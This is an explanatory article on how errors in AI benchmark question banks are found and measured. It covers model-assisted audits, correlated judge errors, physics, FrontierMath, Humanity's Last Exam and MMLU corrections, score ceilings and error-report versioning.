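Tu and colleagues tested whether models could find faults that nobody had planted. In a set of 102 scientific programming tasks that had already passed several rounds of human review, the models found 12 faults that its authors later confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. On another set, five models together found 20 of 24 problems that experts had identified independently. An audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15. The researchers didn't check whether the models' additional warnings were correct.

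*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision, meaning that nearly all the questions it flagged were invalid. The model reviewed 100 school arithmetic questions, about 30 of which human experts judged invalid. Nearly all of these had problems with automatic grading, while only about one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous. The result therefore shows little about how well a model would find wrong keys in a new physics bank.

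False alarms can be much more common when a check relies on disagreement between models. Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, had four models answer 264 exam questions. They tagged a question as ambiguous if at least two models were wrong in different ways, which happened for at least 171 questions, or 65%. Many of these were probably difficult rather than ambiguous.

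The wording of the request can also produce false alarms. In an example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one language error in a short text. When the researchers told it to expect six, it reported six and made up the other five. Organisers should therefore never tell a model how many faults to find, and allow it to report none.

### Shared blind spots

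Asking several models may not solve these problems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 30% of faults. All three would miss a given fault 2.7% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 30% of the time if they always missed the same faults.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models that judged how one sentence relates to another. Together they gave only about as much information as two independent voters would. For $n$ voters whose errors have the same correlation $\rho$, the usual formula for the number of effective votes is

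$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

so a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to reduce nine votes to two. The best single model did as well as the whole panel or better. Choosing models from different companies may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors are about as correlated as those of models from the same company.

A model reviewer can miss a wrong key that matches a mistake models often make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. If such a model reviews a question whose author made the same mistake, it will approve the key, and the tested models will then be marked correct for giving the wrong answer. The risk is greater when models also write the questions. In OenoBench, the models that checked the answers came from three families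 that had written nearly half of the bank.

As in the Leipzig audit, organisers can still compare each key with the models' answers and ask an expert about the disagreements. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a version of this check that takes little work. The researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question in their statistics exams on which at most one model had matched the key, and found two wrong keys among 73 questions. They would have missed any wrong key that two or more models had matched, so an expert should also solve some of the questions on which the models and the key agree.

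## How many published questions turn out to be wrong?

Audits of published question banks have estimated that about 3% to 60% of the questions are faulty. The banks differ in quality, but the auditors also used different methods. Some counted only wrong answer keys, while others also counted missing assumptions. Some checked only the questions that a model had failed instead of the whole bank.

### Three reasons for a lost mark

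A model can lose a mark because it answered wrongly (a model error), because the scoring method rejected a correct answer (a grader error), or because the question or its answer key is faulty (a benchmark error). A team led by Yale University physicists used these categories in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a September 2026 audit of six physics question banks.

One of its grader errors comes from PHYBench, the bank that students at Peking University wrote. Three identical balls lie touching on a smooth surface with a rope tied around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. The solver has to find the tension in the rope when each ball has weight $P$. GPT-5.6 Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the key is $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the key exactly:

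$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}P}{3\times 6} = \frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$$

PHYBench's grading program scores a formula by how much editing it would need to match the answer key, and it gave this answer a zero.

One question in CritPt, a bank of research-level physics questions, doesn't specify which of two conventions to use, and they give different answers. The question concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet in which quantum spins sit on a honeycomb pattern and interact with their neighbours. It sets the strength of the interaction to 1 and asks for the lowest energy to three decimal places. Physicists write each spin in one of two ways, one exactly half as large as the other. Each interaction multiplies two spins, so the energies differ by a factor of four. The auditor fixed the question by writing out the full formula for the energy.

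Other benchmark errors are cruder. One question in PRISM-Physics, a bank of advanced problems from public sources, asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance or speed. In Humanity's Last Exam, a question about the angles between stars asks for the value of

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}$$

The answer key gave $-\sqrt{2}$, but the correct answer is $2-\sqrt{2}$. The author had the right formula and made a mistake in the last step. This fraction can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1, so a reviewer could have rejected the key without solving the problem.

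There were also genuine model errors. In one question, GPT-5.6 Sol found the three numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it treated the fragments as if they had all landed at the same moment.

Auditors who want to repair questions need finer categories. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba rechecked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The team distinguished 19 kinds of fault: five in the question, ten in the worked solution and four in the answer. In each of the five subjects where they made repairs, about 70% or more of the faulty answers were simply wrong, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. The faults in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science,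 95% were errors of notation or formatting that changed the meaning, while in physics the most common fault was an ambiguous or contradictory statement. Formatting faults are usually much easier to repair, because nobody has to redo the science.

### FrontierMath's first estimate and its revision

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) published an error rate when they introduced *FrontierMath*. They reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. They planned more reviews and rewards for people who reported errors.

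In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the bank, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The group believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. A month later it released a second version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

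Chance is unlikely to explain the low first estimate. If 42% of the problems had been faulty and the second reviewers had recognised every fault, the probability of finding at most one faulty problem in a random sample of 20 would have been less than one in a thousand. The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors or applied a looser standard, unless the problems added later were much worse. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the first 300 problems were completed in February 2025 and the 50 in the hardest tier in June 2025, so the early sample can't have been drawn from the whole bank.

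In 2024 the reviewers also couldn't usefully compare the answer keys with models' answers, since the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Few outsiders could report errors, because Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private.

The hardest problems were no more likely than the others to be faulty. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the top tier (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%). But it removed seven of the 19 and only five of the 128, which suggests that the hardest problems are the hardest to repair.

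Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the new version, while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth. Besiroglu and colleagues designed the answers so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A model that matches 87% of the new answer keys has almost certainly confirmed most of them, so the share of wrong keys is unlikely to be much above 13%.

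### How the physicists chose and reviewed questions

For four of the banks, the physics auditors saved time by reviewing only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a special run. The model had up to five attempts at each question in PHYBench and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), and one attempt at each question in the other two. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark (a bank on the theory of solids and other condensed matter), specialists reviewed every question they took on, whether or not a model had answered it correctly.

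| Bank | Questions tested | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
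| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

(The scores are averages over four attempts, except the first one for CritPt, which is an average over five.)

Grader errors were most common in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both used fixed rules to compare formulas. UGPhysics, a bank of undergraduate exercises, also used an LLM judge and had only three grader errors. The auditors switched to an LLM judge for all their corrected scores. A builder who sees a surprisingly low score should therefore read some of the rejected answers before rewriting any questions.

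The classification is less certain than it appears in the table. Physics doctoral students made the judgements for the first four banks. They saw the question, the key, the model's response and an AI's preliminary review, which may have influenced them. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same category for 140, or 71%. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the grader, and either way the model was right to object. In the other 22, one student blamed the model.

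For 174 of the 196 questions (89%), the students therefore agreed on whether the model was at fault. But they rarely blamed the model, so they would often have agreed by chance, and Cohen's kappa is at most about 0.46, which is moderate. For 13 HLE-Physics questions, one student blamed the model and the other blamed the question. A third review settled each dispute. The final count has only eight model errors, so at least five of the 13 were decided in the model's favour.

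### Does a higher score prove that the questions were faulty?

When the auditors removed the 86 faulty questions from HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model had failed all 86 in the special run, and removing failed questions raises a score whether they are faulty or just hard, so the rise doesn't confirm that the questions were faulty.

A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those came from the 86 removed questions, the same answers would give a score on the remaining 116 of

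$$\frac{0.473 \times 202}{202-86} \approx 82\%$$

The actual new score was slightly lower, probably because the model had answered a few of the removed questions correctly in the scored run. The entire rise could therefore have happened even if all 86 questions had been sound, so the evidence that they were faulty is the experts' judgement, not the new score.

Other models' results are weak evidence that the keys were wrong. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played no part in choosing the questions, and their scores rose by 29 and 24 points. If their results on the other questions stayed the same, each had matched the key on only 8% or 9% of the removed ones. Faulty keys could explain this, but so could questions that are hard for every model. Comparing the models' answers with one another would be more informative. If three models independently give the same long formula and it differs from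 the key, the key is probably wrong.

The design also misses faults in the questions that the model passed. GPT-5.6 Sol got 104 of the 202 questions right in at least one attempt, and nobody reviewed those 104, which make up 90% of the 116 questions in the corrected set. Models sometimes match a wrong answer key, and they can also pass a question with a missing assumption by guessing what the author intended. If the experts are right about the 86 questions they judged faulty, at least 43% of HLE-Physics was faulty. A high rate is plausible because the bank admitted only questions that models had failed, and that filter concentrates errors.

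CMT-Benchmark provides much stronger evidence because specialists reviewed all 50 questions. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The auditors used the same LLM judge before and after, and removing one question could have raised the score to 62.2% at most, so the repairs must account for nearly all of the rise, apart from some luck in the attempts.

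These results also show that a model can pass many faulty questions. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had answered all 20 sound questions correctly every time, they would account for only 40 of its original 61 points. The other 21 points must have come from the 30 faulty questions, so the model matched the answer key on those at least 35% of the time. An audit of only the questions the model failed would have missed many of the faulty ones.

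CMT-Benchmark still calls for caution because only one specialist reviewed each question, and the specialists were allowed to use AI tools, which could have drawn their corrections towards the models' answers. Some repairs may also have made a question easier. The repaired version of a question about a quantum magnet specifies that the magnet is one-dimensional and limits one of the statements to the case without an extra magnetic field. Both details are necessary, but they also show the solver what to watch for.

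Repairing questions can also change how models rank. Kimi K3, an open model, ranked narrowly first on the original CMT-Benchmark with 61.5%. After the repairs, it scored 84.2% and ranked third, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. With 49 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

### Why CritPt's score nearly tripled

In CritPt, repairs explain very little of the change in score. The 32.3% score comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and covers all 70 problems. The auditors found specialists for 56 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 under the auditors' evaluation before any changes. After the auditors repaired 19 faulty problems and removed two, it scored 87.5% on the remaining 54.

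The choice of problems can't explain the gap either. Even if every correct answer in the original test came from the 56 problems that the auditors later reviewed, the model's original score on those problems would have been only about 40%. So at least 42 points of the difference must come from how the two groups ran and graded the test, again apart from luck in the attempts.

CritPt's official keys are not public, so the specialists worked out their own. The original grader may have rejected correct formulas, as in PHYBench, or some of the official keys may be wrong. The specialists could also have made mistakes that the model shared, especially if they used AI to check their work. They also let the model use tools, and the original setup may have been different. CritPt's makers could largely settle the matter by comparing their keys with the specialists' solutions, even privately.

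Anthropic's findings give the auditors some support. The company obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 model then scored 88.4%. Anthropic has an interest in high scores for its own models, but the two groups worked separately and both found faults in a large part of the bank.

### Outside audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known dispute about a question bank's accuracy began in July 2025, when FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, had combined human review with an AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

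Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. Their own check of questions in this area found an error rate of about 18%, even after two rounds of review. In the public bank as a whole, experts disputed 15% of answers. The gap between 18% and 29% may be partly because the two groups counted different things. A published paper can contradict an answer without proving it wrong, and an expert working from memory may accept an answer that the latest research has overturned.

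Alibaba's recheck in early 2026 covered all subjects. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and the company's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the repairable questions, which led to 1,143 revisions. The remaining 689 stayed undecided.

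The share of faulty questions is lower than 73%, because many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on questions whose wording or answer key had changed, and by 10 points on the full set of text questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation for the six other models in the table gives 24% to 29%.

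The seven models scored between 8% and 20% on these questions before the repairs and between 43% and 52% afterwards. After the repairs, every model did better on them than on the set as a whole. The repaired questions were evidently not unusually hard, and many had probably got into the bank only because their faults made the models fail. But the people repairing the questions could see the models' answers, and if they tended to adopt those answers, that would also have raised the scores.

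The seven models kept the same order on the full set, with Gemini 3 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.6 second. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. An overall ranking can stay the same despite many errors if they affect all models about equally, but errors can more easily change a comparison based on a small part of the bank.

Some of the repairs are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a faster one draft its words. It asked what share of the drafted words the main model accepts if both models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because tiny rounding differences between two kinds of computation on a chip can change the result. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could defend either answer, so it might have been better to reword the question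 to specify which was meant.

The exam's organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). That score can't show how many errors remain in the questions, because the model may have lost marks through its own mistakes rather than faults in the exam.

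### A comparison with existing exam questions

MMLU's questions come mostly from existing exams and practice material, and its makers did not select them for being hard for models. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to look for wrong answer keys in MMLU. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remained unresolved.

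The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option on the other. One of the wrong keys was for a question about an American who buys an entertainment system made in China. The keyed answer was that the purchase lowers both US net exports and US output (GDP). GDP actually stays the same, because the purchase adds to consumer spending and the import subtracts the same amount.

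Agreement among the models against a key was therefore a very reliable sign that the key was wrong, but it missed most wrong keys. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and all 12 models had agreed against the original key in only 34 of those cases.

These figures give a rough estimate of the total. Unanimous models caught 34 of the 85 known errors, or 40%. They also caught 29 errors among questions that the earlier review hadn't covered. If they caught 40% there too, about 73 of those questions have wrong keys. Adding the 85 known errors gives about 158 wrong keys, or about 3% of the 5,406 questions. The true figure could well be higher, since the earlier reviewers may have missed some errors in the questions they covered.

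The 3% rate is far below the rates for the expert-written banks, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Yue and Vance counted only wrong keys, whereas the physicists also counted missing assumptions. Exam questions are also easier to check, and teachers and students had often used them before they were added to a bank. The difference is still large enough to suggest that original, very difficult questions need much more checking than borrowed ones.

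### The highest reachable score

Wrong keys limit how high even a perfect model can score. If a share $f$ of the questions is faulty and a perfect model matches the key on a share $g$ of those, its score is

$$1 - f(1-g)$$

If 10% of the questions are faulty and a model never matches their answer keys, it can score at most 90%. If the questions are multiple choice and it matches a quarter of the faulty keys by luck, the limit is 92.5%. A missing assumption does less harm than a wrong key when most solvers would guess what the author meant.

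The highest score a model could reach on Humanity's Last Exam by answering correctly depends on which audit is most accurate. The models in Alibaba's test matched about 14% of the original keys on the changed questions. At that rate, a perfect model would score about 78% if 26% of all questions are faulty, and about 87% if only 15% are. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, so faulty questions may account for most of its remaining errors, and further gains on the original version would be hard to interpret. A model that scored well above the limit would probably have learned some of the wrong answers from the published bank.

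Faulty questions also narrow the gap between good models' scores. Suppose two models answer 80% and 95% of the sound questions correctly. If 40% of the bank is faulty and neither model ever gives the answer marked correct on a faulty question, they will score 48% and 57%, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. If both models answer the same questions, the faulty ones add nothing to the comparison, so the bank would need about 1.7 times as many questions as one with no faults to measure the gap with the same relative precision.

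### Versions and error reports

A corrected bank needs a new version number, because scores on the old and new questions are not comparable. Epoch AI labels the revised FrontierMath "v2", states how many problems it corrected and removed in each group, and keeps a link to the first version. A public bank can also list every change. The following entries continue the invented example of the fog bell and the hovercraft.

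| Version | Change | Reason | What to do with earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Key of question 17 changed from 9.00 to 9.09 seconds | The author had used the formula for a moving bell | Grade the stored answers again |
| 1.2 | "Through still air" added to question 17 | A reader pointed out that wind changes the answer | Run the models again on this question |
| 1.3 | Question 31 removed | Two experts could not agree on the answer | Recalculate the scores without it |

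If publishers store every model's full answers, the first and third kinds of change take almost no extra work. The second requires new runs, and some older models may no longer be available. For those models, publishers should mark the old score as belonging to version 1.1 rather than guess at an adjustment.

A question bank should accept error reports for as long as people quote its scores. Humanity's Last Exam invited reports until 21 March 2025 and settled on its final 2,500 questions on 3 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. FutureHouse published its findings three months later. Outside groups have since made corrected versions, so two reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam may be based on different questions.

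A useful error report identifies the question, gives the proposed answer and includes the working or a source. The organisers can send it to the question's author and to an independent expert who doesn't know which answer most models give. They should also record rejected reports, with reasons, because other readers will raise the same objections. Labelling disputed questions "under review" lets users calculate scores with and without them.

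The makers of a private bank, who get few reports of errors, can pay outside specialists to review a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the error rate. The sample must include questions that models have passed. If reviewers carefully check 50 questions from a bank of 500 and find five faulty ones, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show whether the whole bank needs another review.
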